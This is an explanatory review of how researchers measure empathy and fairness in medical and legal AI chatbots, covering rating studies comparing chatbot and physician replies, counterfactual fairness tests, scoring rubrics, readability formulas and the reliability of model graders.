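# Empathy and Fairness in Medical and Legal AI Assistants: Cases and Measurements

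## What an accurate answer can still get wrong

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which are computer programs that have learned from a very large body of text to produce written replies. Many people now ask chatbots medical and legal questions that they would once have taken to a doctor or a lawyer, or kept to themselves. Researchers have mostly tested them for accuracy, often with questions from professional examinations. A smaller body of research examines empathy, which concerns how a reply responds to the person who asked, and fairness, which concerns whether people in the same position get the same help and whether a decision suits the case.

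An answer can be accurate without being empathetic or fair, as this invented example shows. A woman learns from her hospital's website that her mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, was "incomplete" and that she must come back. She tells the clinic's chatbot that her mother died of breast cancer and asks what the result means. The chatbot replies: "Your result indicates an incomplete assessment requiring additional diagnostic imaging. A minority of recalled patients subsequently receive a diagnosis of malignancy."

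A doctor could give this reply full marks for correctness, because an incomplete result does call for more images and most women who go back for them turn out not to have cancer. The same doctor might give it two out of five for tone, because it doesn't acknowledge the mother's death and puts its one reassuring fact in a sentence that a frightened reader could easily take as bad news.

To check for fairness, the tester sends the same message again with one detail changed, such as the woman's name or an added remark that she left school at fifteen. Suppose the new reply mentions the extra images but omits the fact that most women in her position do not have cancer. Every sentence in it is true, and a marker who saw it alone would pass it. The marker would have to compare the two replies to notice that the second patient got less information.

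An accurate answer to a legal question can also lack empathy or be unfair. A tenant spends the start of the month in hospital, pays the rent four days late and asks whether the landlord can end the lease. If the lease and local law allow it, "Yes, the landlord may terminate" is correct but curt to someone who may lose a home. It is also unfair if the assistant would have given a tenant with a different name the address of a legal aid office. If a court can excuse the delay, whether the hospital stay is a good enough reason to do so is a further question, which did not arise with the mammogram.

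### Empathy, equal treatment and equity

Clinical empathy means understanding a patient's situation and feelings, and showing that understanding in a way that helps care. Its cognitive side is grasping what someone thinks and feels, such as recognizing that a daughter is afraid because her mother died. Its affective side is responding with fitting emotion, such as being moved by her situation. A tester can score only a language model's wording, and sorrowful wording is not evidence that the model feels sorrow. Most rating studies measure perceived empathy, which is the empathy a reader or patient reports finding in a reply, regardless of what produced it.

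Equal treatment means that people whose cases differ only in an irrelevant detail get the same substance, though not necessarily in the same words. Using plainer sentences for a woman who left school at fifteen may be good clinical empathy, but leaving out a reassuring fact is not. Procedural fairness concerns how someone reaches a decision, such as whether a tenant could put his side and got reasons, regardless of whether he won. Equity means departing from a rule, or softening it, because applying it strictly would be unjust in the particular case.

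Equal treatment and equity can conflict. If two tenants each pay rent four days late, one because of a hospital stay and the other out of forgetfulness, a court that enforces the lease against both treats them equally but may do the sick tenant an injustice. Excusing only the sick tenant gives different results to two people with the same arrears. Whether the cases are alike depends on whether illness is a relevant difference, and people can disagree about which facts are relevant. The law has settled this for some facts. A tenant's ethnicity, for example, should not affect the outcome, and lawyers call such a fact an extra-legal factor. The role of sympathy is more contested, so experiments on formalism (deciding by rule and precedent alone) in AI judges are hard to treat as simple evidence for or against their fairness.

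### The instruments

The simplest way to measure empathy is with a human rating scale. People mark each reply, say from 1 for "not empathetic" to 5 for "very empathetic", and the researchers average the marks. In blinded comparisons of chatbots with doctors, the raters do not know who wrote each reply. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, a May 2025 viewpoint article on testing medical AI, Sun, Gibbons and colleagues ask researchers to report how closely the raters agree, because the marks are subjective.

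In a counterfactual test, the researcher submits the same case twice with one detail changed, such as the person's sex, and checks whether the answer changes. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so even identical submissions can produce different answers. A careful tester therefore runs each version many times and counts only a difference larger than this background variation. The test can establish that the changed detail affected the answer, but it can't establish whether it should have, which is a question about equity.

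A rubric is a written list of criteria, each with points, against which someone scores an answer. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LexRubric*, had legal experts write 12,337 criteria for 649 questions about Chinese law. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and the negative ones describe errors. An answer's score rate is:

score rate = points for all criteria the answer meets ÷ sum of all positive points available

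In one example, three creditors have claims on the same car: a garage holding it against an unpaid repair bill, a lender with a registered mortgage, and another lender who later took the car as a pledge. A model ranked the claims correctly and earned 26 points, with 8 for putting the garage first, 8 for placing the mortgage ahead of the pledge, and 10 for stating the full order. It earned no points for the Civil Code articles it failed to cite or for the advice it omitted about checking the registration documents.

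Marking thousands of criteria by hand is slow and expensive, so Chen and colleagues gave most of the work to a model grader, a language model that scores another model's answers. For each criterion, it decided only whether the answer met it. Papers often call this method "LLM-as-a-judge", which can be confusing because the field also studies AI judges. An AI judge is a language model that a researcher or a court asks to decide a legal case, for example whether a tenant keeps a flat. The grader in *LexRubric* agreed with legal experts on 79% of individual criteria, but these mostly concerned legal content, so the figure does not establish how often it would agree with them on empathy.

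The reading grade needs no grader at all. It is the Flesch-Kincaid estimate of how many years of US schooling a text demands:

reading grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

The chatbot's reply about the mammogram has 21 words, 2 sentences and 53 syllables, which gives a grade of about 18, beyond a university degree. A version in shorter words is "The scan did not show enough, so you need more pictures. Most people who get this call do not have cancer." It also has 21 words in 2 sentences, but only 25 syllables, which gives a grade of about 2.6. The formula measures only length, so shuffling the words within each sentence would not change the grade, and a brutal message in short words would score as well as a kind one.

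### How models do on knowledge tests

The best models now do better than human experts on some medical examinations. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested fourteen models in September 2026 on 3,076 questions from four sets. The table gives the highest model score on each set.

| Question set | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA-USMLE (US medical licensing exam) | 94.7% | 87% |
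| MedMCQA (Indian medical entrance exams) | 83.8% | 90% |
| PubMedQA (conclusions of research abstracts) | 81.6% | 78% |
| MedBullets (practice cases for the US exam) | 89.1% | no published figure |

All fourteen models, including one with only 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), beat the 60% pass mark on the US exam. The sample contained no Claude or Gemini models, so the top scores probably understate what was possible at the time. Results were similar in *KorMedMCQA-V* (2026), where all five proprietary models passed Korea's 2022 and 2023 licensing exams, judged on the questions that were available.

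Question format affects scores considerably. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the answer choices and had a model grade free-text answers, the average score across twelve models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. The comparison excluded PubMedQA, whose answers are yes, no or maybe. Some of the drop may occur because a question written to have one best answer out of four can have several defensible answers without the choices. Memorization appears to explain only some of the models' correct answers. The strongest models could reconstruct about a quarter of the hidden questions from the answer choices alone, but for every model, the largest group of questions was those it answered correctly and could not reconstruct.

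Law has fewer recent results, and they mostly come from models behind the current frontier. According to *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), Katz and colleagues reported that GPT-4, a 2023 model, outperformed 90% of human candidates on the US Uniform Bar Examination, while other studies placed models below the average of top law students on open-ended work. In *TW-LegalBench* (2026), five models met the admission threshold of Taiwan's bar exam on written answers, but the graders were also models. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) reports that a small open model scored 88 out of 175 points on the multiple-choice part of Japan's 2026 bar exam, and 104 when it could look up legal texts. The pass mark was 99 and human candidates averaged 118. Scores for the same system varied by 10 to 16 points between runs, so the system that scored 104 could fail on another run.

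Exam scores also seem to overstate legal assistants' abilities somewhat. Most of the strong models that Chen and colleagues tested did better on exam-style questions than on consultations based on real users' queries. Kimi K2.6, which had the highest overall score, got 81.6% on the exam questions and 72.8% on the consultations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 did better on the consultations, by about three points each.

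Multiple-choice scores don't measure tone, because each answer is only a letter. They don't measure equal treatment either. The best score on the US licensing questions leaves about 68 wrong answers out of 1,273, and it would be the same whether those 68 were spread evenly over all patients or all concerned women. Even a breakdown by sex would not be enough, because the women and men in the questions have different illnesses. A test of equal treatment would need pairs of questions that differ only in the patient's sex. The *LexRubric* consultations are closer to real use, but the rubric has no separate heading for empathy or equal treatment. Its six headings are legal accuracy, reasoning, completeness, clarity (which includes suitable wording for the user), task compliance, and ethics and safety.

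Licensing bodies test human doctors on more than knowledge. Sun and colleagues point out that British medical students must pass a test of clinical and professional skills as well as a multiple-choice paper. They doubt that a knowledge exam can measure empathy, and suggest having a chatbot talk with an actor who plays someone who has just received tragic news. They note that a joke might be a kind response to a friend in a bad mood, but not to this person. Google's medical chatbot AMIE has already taken a broadly similar test, in which patient actors and specialists rated its communication, including how it responded to emotions.

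### A proposal for four separate scores

Since one number leaves out so much, an obvious remedy is to report several. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) propose four in *Beyond Benchmarks*, a survey of more than 200 tests that shares its main title with the article by Sun and colleagues. IQ covers general knowledge and reasoning, and PQ, the professional quotient, covers skill in a field such as medicine or law. EQ, the emotional quotient, covers emotional understanding as well as agreement with human preferences and ethical norms. VQ, the value quotient, covers a model's economic, social, ethical and environmental effects.

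They say a model acquires IQ in pre-training on general text, PQ in fine-tuning on examples from a field, and EQ in reinforcement learning on human preferences between answers. VQ comes from monitoring after release. Developers could use these links to diagnose problems, since a low EQ score would lead them to examine the reinforcement learning stage.

For this to work, the four scores have to measure different things. Wang and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.23 between them, so one score would account for only about 5% of the variation in another. That would be good evidence that exam results are a poor guide to empathy. But they give no table of the underlying data, so readers cannot check which models and tests went into the average. Noisy tests would also produce a low correlation, even if the abilities were closely related.

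They then combine the scores into an overall utility:

U = C_IQ × (η_PQ × C_PQ) × (η_EQ × C_EQ) × (η_VQ × C_VQ)

Each C is a score between 0 and 1, and each η is the share of ability that carries over from one level to the next. Because the terms multiply, a high IQ cannot make up for a very low EQ. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model with an IQ of 0.95 and an EQ of 0.20, which they say has a utility of about zero, but the formula gives 0.19 when every other term is at its maximum of 1. They call the formula a conceptual model and leave η for others to measure, so it expresses their view that the weakest ability limits the whole but does not test that view.

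The evidence is thinnest on medical and judicial assistants. Wang and colleagues write that high IQ without enough EQ may lead to "technically correct but socially harmful outputs", which describes the mammogram reply fairly well, but they give no example and report no test of a medical or judicial assistant for empathy or fairness. The medical and legal tests in their catalogue are listed under PQ and mostly measure knowledge and professional tasks. Most of the 37 tests under EQ concern safety or social bias, and only one, EQ-Bench, is about emotion. In its 171 questions, a model predicts how strongly the characters in a dialogue feel particular emotions. This is closer to cognitive empathy than anything in a licensing exam, but it doesn't test how the model would answer a frightened person. On fairness, Wang and colleagues cite a study in which performance varied by up to 37% across sensitive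 scenarios, but it used general conversations rather than ones from a clinic or a court.

A more empirical way to decide how many scores are needed is to look for patterns in models' results across many tasks. Sun and colleagues describe work by Burnell and colleagues, who did this for many models on 27 cognitive tasks and found that three underlying abilities (reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling) accounted for 82% of the variation. None of the tasks called for empathy, so it could not have emerged as a fourth. To find out whether empathy is separate from medical knowledge, researchers would have to give the same models both a licensing exam and scored conversations with patients or actors.

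## Patient messages answered by chatbots and by doctors

*Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known comparison of chatbots and doctors on empathy. The researchers drew 195 questions at random from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where volunteers answer medical questions and moderators check their credentials. Each question already had a reply from a verified physician. In December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, the researchers put the same questions to the chatbot, which then ran on the GPT-3.5 model.

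Three blinded raters from a team of five health professionals read each pair of replies, for a total of 585 evaluations. They picked the better reply and rated both from 1 to 5 for the quality of the information and for "empathy or bedside manner". They preferred the chatbot's reply 78.6% of the time. The chatbot averaged 4.13 for quality and 3.65 for empathy, while the physicians averaged 3.26 and 2.15.

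One person had splashed bleach in an eye and was afraid of going blind. In three short sentences, the physician said it sounded fine, advised flushing the eye, and gave the phone number for Poison Control. ChatGPT said it was sorry to hear this, explained how to rinse the eye for 15 minutes, listed the symptoms that called for a doctor, and said that blindness was unlikely. The raters gave the physician 2.33 for empathy and ChatGPT 4.67. In another case, involving a blow to the head, all three raters preferred ChatGPT's reply even though they rated the physician's list of warning signs higher for quality.

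The raters also co-wrote the paper, and they did not check accuracy separately. The model is long out of date, but newer ones also compare well with physicians replying on Reddit. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (2026), assessors agreed more than 90% of the time that Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies to Reddit health questions were empathetic. GPT-5 did not reach that level, but physicians' replies on Reddit received significantly more negative ratings than the AI replies.

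### How large the difference is

*AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies comparing the empathy of chatbots and human professionals. In 13 of them, raters found at least one chatbot significantly more empathetic than the professionals. Both exceptions were in dermatology. A slightly different set of 13 studies had data that could be pooled, and their average effect size was 0.87 in favour of AI.

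An effect size puts results from different rating scales into a common unit:

effect size = (average for AI replies − average for human replies) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. In the study by Ayers and colleagues, the gap in empathy was 1.5 points and the standard deviation was about 0.79. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation gives an effect size of 1.9. A randomly drawn AI reply gets a higher rating than a randomly drawn human reply half the time when the effect size is 0, about 73% of the time when it is 0.87, and about 91% of the time when it is 1.9.

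Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Empathy*, reviewed research on emotional support more generally and found a lower Hedges' g of 0.54, based on 19 effect sizes that all favoured AI. Hedges' g is the same ratio with a slight downward correction for small samples. At 0.54, the AI reply would score higher than the human reply in about 65% of pairs.

Neither average helps much in predicting what would happen in a particular clinic. Howcroft and colleagues estimate that 97% of the variation between their studies reflects real differences rather than chance. The effect sizes range from 0.99 in favour of dermatologists to 2.08 in favour of GPT-4 over hospital staff answering complaints. Some of the spread comes from how the effect sizes were calculated. Ayers and colleagues averaged three raters' marks for each reply, which cancels out some of the raters' disagreement. This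 reduces the standard deviation and so increases the effect size.

Another weakness is that 14 of the 15 studies used an unvalidated measure of empathy, in most cases a single question. The remaining study used the CARE scale, a ten-item questionnaire designed for consultations, and found an effect of 0.15, the smallest of those that favoured AI. It covered only four patient emails, so its result isn't conclusive, but it is a reason to be wary of the larger effects.

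### Whether the comparison is fair to doctors

The physicians on r/AskDocs were unpaid and were writing to strangers. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, reused 65 of these exchanges and warn that they probably don't represent how physicians write to their own patients. Only two of the 15 studies in the review by Howcroft and colleagues had clinicians answering their own patients with the records available. In one, on internal medicine, GPT-4 had an advantage of 0.48, about half the overall average. In the other, the dermatology study, the doctors had an advantage of 0.99 over the older GPT-3.5. The chatbots' advantage therefore shrank or reversed where the doctors' replies were most realistic, though this comes from only two studies.

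A survey at Duke University's health system also found a slight preference for AI replies. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025), physicians wrote replies as they normally would to three invented messages: a refill request, a question about a side effect and a question about a possible cancer on a scan. GPT-3.5 answered the same messages, and physicians minimally edited its replies. The 1,455 respondents, nearly all past or current patients, rated the AI replies higher by 0.30 points out of 5 for satisfaction and 0.43 for feeling cared for.

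Length accounts for part of the chatbots' lead. ChatGPT's replies in the 2023 study averaged 211 words and the physicians' 52, and readers may see a longer message as more caring. Raters preferred ChatGPT's replies 78.6% of the time overall, but 62.0% of the time when the physician's reply was among the longest quarter. In a small study of breast reconstruction questions included by Howcroft and colleagues, ChatGPT's lead in empathy was no longer significant when its replies were brief. *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages* (2024) reports that longer replies from clinicians were associated with higher satisfaction, while the length of AI replies made no significant difference.

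But length can't be the whole explanation. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, paid people with a background in psychology to answer requests for emotional support. Their replies averaged 234 words. Two of the three models tested averaged only 147 and 166 words, yet raters found both more empathetic than the human writers.

Another problem is that none of the raters in the 15 studies had asked the questions themselves. Ruben and colleagues got somewhat closer by asking 1,454 members of the public to imagine that they were the patient. These readers gave ChatGPT 3.25 for empathy and the physicians 2.60, less than half the gap in the health professionals' ratings. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (2026) summarizes a study in which 64 real patients gave GPT-4 an average of 4.18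 and physicians 2.70. So the chatbots' lead does not depend on having clinicians as raters, although people who read a stranger's question are not waiting for the answer in the way the stranger is.

All this evidence comes from text, and whether the results hold beyond text remains untested. One study in the review turned the model's replies into speech for patients, but the raters scored the transcript. Raters in these comparisons therefore could not credit a doctor for pausing, leaning forward or noticing that a patient had gone quiet. The results apply to written messages, which are a growing but still small part of medical work.

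### Telling readers that AI wrote the reply

Nearly all of these studies used blinded raters, but the raters may often have guessed which replies came from a chatbot. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (2025), a study of advice about medicines in which physicians outperformed ChatGPT, three blinded evaluators identified the chatbot's replies in 69, 70 and 70 of 70 cases. A clinic that follows the usual ethical advice would tell patients when a chatbot wrote a reply, so the effect of knowing this matters in practice.

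Ruben and colleagues separated the effect of the text from the effect of the label. Each participant read one reply, from either ChatGPT or a physician, with a label that was true for some readers and false for others. The average empathy ratings were:

| Real author | Readers told "physician" | Readers told "chatbot" |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Physician | 2.58 | 2.33 |

Replies scored 0.25 to 0.35 points lower when readers believed a chatbot had written them, whoever the real author was. Under the same label, ChatGPT's replies scored about one point higher than the doctors'. With honest labels on both, ChatGPT would still lead by 3.30 to 2.58. The exact size of the text effect is uncertain because ChatGPT's overall average of 3.25 does not fit well with the table, where both of its scores are higher.

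The Duke survey found a smaller penalty. Satisfaction was 0.13 points lower when the message carried an AI label than when it carried a doctor's name, and 0.09 points lower than when it had no label. The penalty was no larger for the message about possible cancer than for the one about a refill, although the researchers had expected people to mind AI more in serious cases.

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people in which AI wrote all the replies and only the label, human or AI, changed. Here too, people found the replies less empathetic when they believed that AI had written them. One explanation, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* (2026), is that people value empathy partly for what the giver gives up to offer it. A chatbot gives up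 nothing by replying, unlike a friend who spends an hour listening.

In a study of emotional-support chats outside medicine, cited by Howcroft and colleagues, AI-assisted replies lost their advantage once people learned that AI had helped write them. Ong and colleagues conclude that people tend to prefer human empathy, even if they have to wait for it. A patient asking about a side effect may care less about who wrote the reply than someone who is grieving, because the patient also wants information.

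Both Ruben and colleagues and Cavalier and colleagues favour telling patients that AI was used, despite the penalty. The Duke team found that the most popular wording described the message as written by the doctor "with the support of automated tools". This understates the model's role in a message it drafted from start to finish.

### Well-liked replies that follow a template

Gueorguieva and colleagues defined ten tactics that a coder can recognize in a reply, such as validating a feeling, paraphrasing what the person said, giving advice, asking a question, or sharing a similar experience (self-disclosure). Human coders marked these tactics, phrase by phrase, in 290 human and 303 model replies to 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. Separate raters scored the replies for empathy, with averages of 3.71 for the human writers, 4.14 for Llama 3.1, 4.18 for GPT-4 Turbo and 4.20 for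 Qwen 2.5.

By giving each tactic a letter, the researchers turned every reply into a string that they could search for patterns. The shortest version of the template they found is:

X? [PV]+ [XE]? [AIP]+

X stands for an expression of emotion, P for a paraphrase, V for validation, E for encouragement, A for advice and I for information. A question mark makes an item optional, and a plus sign means one or more of the tactics in the brackets, in any order. A reply to the woman with the incomplete mammogram might follow the template like this: "I'm so sorry you're dealing with this (X). You lost your mother to breast cancer, and now you've been called back (P). Anyone would be frightened (V). Most women in your position do not have cancer (I). Ask the clinic for the earliest appointment (A)."

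The longest version of the template adds further rounds of support and advice. It fitted 83% to 90% of the model replies and 40% of the human ones. Because the researchers had built the template from these same replies, they tested it again on 1,000 new posts, with newer models and with popular Reddit comments as the human replies. This time a language model did the coding. The template fitted 60% to 83% of the model replies and only 6% of the comments. The human figure was low partly because 68% of the commenters told a story of their own, and the template does not include self-disclosure.

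None of the posts was a medical query, but ChatGPT's medical replies seem to have similar features. Ruben and colleagues had trained coders score the r/AskDocs replies and found more validation, reassurance and praise in ChatGPT's than in the physicians'. The largest difference was in how rushed the replies seemed, which the coders scored at 2.42 out of 3 for the physicians and 1.11 for ChatGPT. In an interview with the Association for Psychological Science, the psychologist Mark Thornton compared such replies to the average of many people's guesses, which is often better than most of the individual guesses. By that comparison, a model trained on many human attempts at comfort would produce something like their average, without the clumsy parts.

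A template is not necessarily bad for the patient. The mammogram reply above is much kinder than the one the clinic's chatbot gave, and a patient who reads only one reply can't tell that thousands of others follow the same template. Someone who gets one every month might start to notice. Ruben and colleagues suggest that the replies may have scored well partly because patients rarely hear such phrases from physicians. If so, the advantage would fade as the phrases become common.

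The template also leaves out questions, which appeared in only 1% to 11% of the model replies in the first study. Doctors often need to ask something before they can give a useful answer, but a rater who sees a single reply has little reason to reward a question. Ruben and colleagues excluded replies that asked for more information, because those replies implied that the conversation had continued.

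### Reading grades, sentiment and what patients thought

Barone, Di Serio and colleagues (2026), in *Can "AI" be a Doctor?*, tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and measured tone with software as well as by asking people. They chose 50 questions from MedQuAD, a collection drawn from US National Institutes of Health websites, and 50 that patients sent to physicians on iCliniq, an online consultation service. They treat the reference answers in both sets as physicians' writing, although the MedQuAD answers are closer to encyclopedia entries than to replies to a patient.

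GPT-5's answers had a reading grade of 16.91 on MedQuAD and 17.60 on iCliniq, compared with 11.47 and 12.50 for the physicians' answers. By that measure, GPT-5 wrote for people with a university degree, while the physicians wrote for people who had finished or nearly finished secondary school. However, the researchers had instructed the models to write "in a formal, scientific tone, in the third person". Two older models, Mixtral and Med-PaLM 2, stayed close to the physicians' level under the same instruction, so GPT-5 does seem prone to dense prose when asked to write formally. It is unclear from these figures how it would answer a patient who simply typed a question.

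The study's "empathy prompt" has a similar problem. "Plain-language prompt" would be a better name, because it specifies simple language, short sentences and a lower Flesch-Kincaid score but doesn't mention the patient's feelings. With this prompt, GPT-5's reading grade fell from 16.91 to 10.04 on MedQuAD and from 17.60 to 13.06 on iCliniq. This is good evidence that GPT-5 can write plainly on request, but not that asking for empathy makes its writing simpler.

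Barone and colleagues measured tone with a sentiment classifier, a program that sorts texts into five classes from "very negative" to "very positive". On MedQuAD, it rated 37% of the physicians' answers "very negative", compared with 43% of Mixtral's and 45% of Med-PaLM 2's. The researchers describe this as models amplifying negative tone, but with about 50 answers each, the difference is only three or four answers. Claude's share was 82%, which they attribute to the classifier's reaction to cautious wording. The plain-language prompt reduced the share for all four models, to 22% for GPT-5 and 48% for Claude. Most of the answers that were no longer "very negative" were rated neutral, which doesn't mean they were empathetic.

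On iCliniq, the classifier labelled 28% of GPT-5's replies very negative. A second program, which detects 28 emotions, labelled "caring" as the main emotion in 92% of the same replies, so at least 20% of the replies received both labels. This may well be because a general-purpose classifier reacts to grim words even in a kind sentence, such as "I'm so sorry that your mother died of cancer."

In the study, patients also rated tone and trust, and clinicians rated accuracy, all on a scale from 1 to 5. Neither group knew who wrote each reply. The table gives the iCliniq results, with arrows showing the change from the formal prompt to the plain-language one.

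| Author | Very negative | Tone (patients) | Trust (patients) | Accuracy (clinicians) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 6% | 4.65 | 4.60 | 5.00 |
| GPT-5 | 28% → 16% | 4.75 → 4.88 | 4.70 → 4.85 | 4.50 → 3.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6% → 10% | 4.70 → 4.80 | 4.65 → 4.75 | 5.00 → 1.50 |
| Mixtral | 14% → 2% | 4.25 → 4.35 | 4.30 → 4.40 | 3.00 → 2.00 |
| Med-PaLM 2 | 10% → 4% | 4.15 → 4.50 | 4.20 → 4.55 | 2.50 → 1.50 |

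Patients rated the tone of GPT-5's formal replies slightly above that of the physicians' replies, although the sentiment classifier had marked more than four times as many of GPT-5's as very negative. On MedQuAD, they rated Claude's tone 3.10 and that of the reference answers 2.30, again the reverse of the classifier's order. The sentiment score seems to depend more on how grim or hesitant the wording is than on how a reader feels afterwards, which makes it a poor measure of empathy. The reading grade was also a poor guide to what patients found clear. They rated GPT-5's formal iCliniq replies 4.80 for ease of understanding and the physicians' 4.70, although their reading grades differed by five.

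The patients' ratings also bear on whether forum doctors are a fair comparison. Patients rated the tone of MedQuAD's encyclopedia-like answers 2.30, but they rated physicians answering real people on iCliniq 4.65, nearly as high as the best models. The low MedQuAD score may reflect a dislike of reference prose rather than of doctors.

The plain-language prompt raised patients' trust in every model while clinicians' ratings of accuracy fell, which is the most worrying pattern in the table. Claude's replies dropped from 5.00 to 1.50 for accuracy and gained a tenth of a point in trust. But the spread of the clinicians' scores suggests that each average rests on only two ratings. Several sets of physicians' answers rewritten by models averaged 3.00 for accuracy, apparently from one rating of 1 and one of 5. Another entry has a spread that is impossible on a five-point scale. The physicians' original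 answers scored a perfect 5.00 throughout, so no model could have beaten them. A larger panel of clinicians would be needed to establish whether plainer replies really lost accuracy as they gained trust.

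## Whether a model can grade empathy

Many researchers use a model grader in place of a panel of patients or clinicians. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found 134 healthcare studies that did so between January 2023 and February 2026. When a grader checks facts, researchers can give it a reference answer or a clinical guideline. Empathy has no reference answer, so the main evidence that a grader works is its agreement with people, who often disagree with each other.

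### How a grader arrives at a score

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) used a prompt that first told the grading model it was an expert in empathic communication. The prompt then gave seven short lessons on what to look for, each with a flawed reply and a better one. In one lesson, a 52-year-old has just lost a job, and the supporter answers that 52 is still young and asks about unemployment benefits. The lesson explains that this reply skips over the person's fear.

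The prompt then gave three example conversations with experts' scores, the conversation to be graded, and a question with its scale. One question was how much the supporter validated the other person's emotions, from 1 for "not at all" to 5 for "very much". The model had to answer with only a number.

Other researchers ask the grader to choose between two replies. The grader might see two answers to the woman with the incomplete mammogram and pick the more supportive one. This avoids having a grader give nearly everything a 4 or a 5, but comparing every pair of 16 replies to one message takes 120 judgments, while scoring each reply separately takes 16.

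A model grading empathy can favor a reply for reasons unrelated to empathy. Li and colleagues list preferences for the first answer in a pair, longer answers, fluent but weak reasoning, and text from related models. *The Biased Oracle* found that models can also over- or under-rate their own empathy. Researchers can reduce these biases by shuffling the order, hiding the source, controlling for length and repeating the judgment. They then have people score some of the same replies and measure how closely their scores match the model's.

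### Agreement on average and agreement case by case

Suppose that people score four replies for empathy and two graders score the same four:

| Reply | People | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Average | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Correlation with people | | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted kappa with people | | 0 | 0.71 |

Grader A's average score matches the people's exactly, but its individual scores are unreliable. It gives a 4 to a reply that people scored 2, and a 1 to a reply that they scored 3. Grader B scores every reply one point too high but ranks the replies in the same order as people do.

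Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. It ignores constant generosity, so Grader B gets a perfect 1. Weighted kappa also takes account of how far apart the scores are:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared gap on the same reply ÷ average squared gap when scores are paired at random)

For Grader A, both averages are 2.5, so kappa is 0, meaning agreement is no better than chance. For Grader B, the averages are 1 and 3.5, so kappa is 0.71. Another common statistic, the intraclass correlation (ICC), has two versions, only one of which penalizes a grader for being too generous by the same amount every time.

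Model graders often do better on averages than on single replies. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), model graders and people scored 300 replies for traits such as deference and guardedness. Correlations on single replies ranged from 0.14 to 0.60, and agreement improved substantially when the researchers averaged the scores for each model. Errors that cancel out over hundreds of replies are tolerable when choosing between two chatbots, but a clinic that wants to catch the one reply that will hurt a patient needs accurate scores for individual replies.

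Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, measured the generosity of model graders separately from their ranking. Four model graders and three experts with psychiatric training scored ten replies to each of 1,000 mental-health conversations. The models gave systematically higher scores than the experts, and their agreement with the experts was less certain on empathy than on guidance or information. Badawi and colleagues averaged each chatbot's scores over all the conversations before calculating the ICC, so even the favourable results concern averages.

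### Agreement close to that of experts

The strongest evidence for model graders comes from Kumar and colleagues. Kellogg Insight's *Can AI Help Humans with Empathy?* (2026) reports that in their study, models were nearly as good as experts at recognizing empathy and far more reliable than non-experts. In the study, three experts, three models and many crowd workers (people paid for small online tasks) graded 200 text conversations in which one person shared a problem and another offered support. They used 21 questions from four frameworks for scoring empathy, three established and one new.

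The median weighted kappa between pairs of experts was 0.58. Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the experts it was 0.60, and between the crowd workers and the experts it was 0.33. (The paper's discussion gives 0.20 for the crowd, but its own results for the 21 questions give 0.33.) The medians hide large differences between questions:

| What the question asks about | Experts with each other | Model with experts | Crowd with experts |
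|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging the person to say more | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Making the person feel cared for | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| Validating emotions | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Empathy, as a single question | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Dismissing emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

Agreement was highest where the grader could look for something visible in the text, such as a question or advice. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026) reports a partly similar pattern. Its model and human raters had an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.73 on whether a therapist explored the client's experience and 0.60 on emotional reactions. The human raters also agreed less with each other on emotional reactions. Matthew Groh, a researcher on the Kumar paper, told Kellogg Insight that model graders "are only as reliable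 as the framework is."

That doesn't explain the last row of the table, where the experts agreed moderately well about which supporters had dismissed the other person's emotions, but the model mostly failed to match them. This is a serious weakness in a grader for medical chatbots, because a dismissive reply is one of the things a clinic would most want to catch.

The headline figure also somewhat overstates how well the models did. Kumar and colleagues compared individual experts with each other, but compared the model with the median of all three experts, which is steadier than one expert's scores. Gemini was also the best of the three models, with a median of 0.53 in the paper's supplement, compared with 0.52 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.40 for GPT-4o. The three experts were co-authors of the paper, although they scored the conversations independently. All three models are now old, and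 newer ones may do better.

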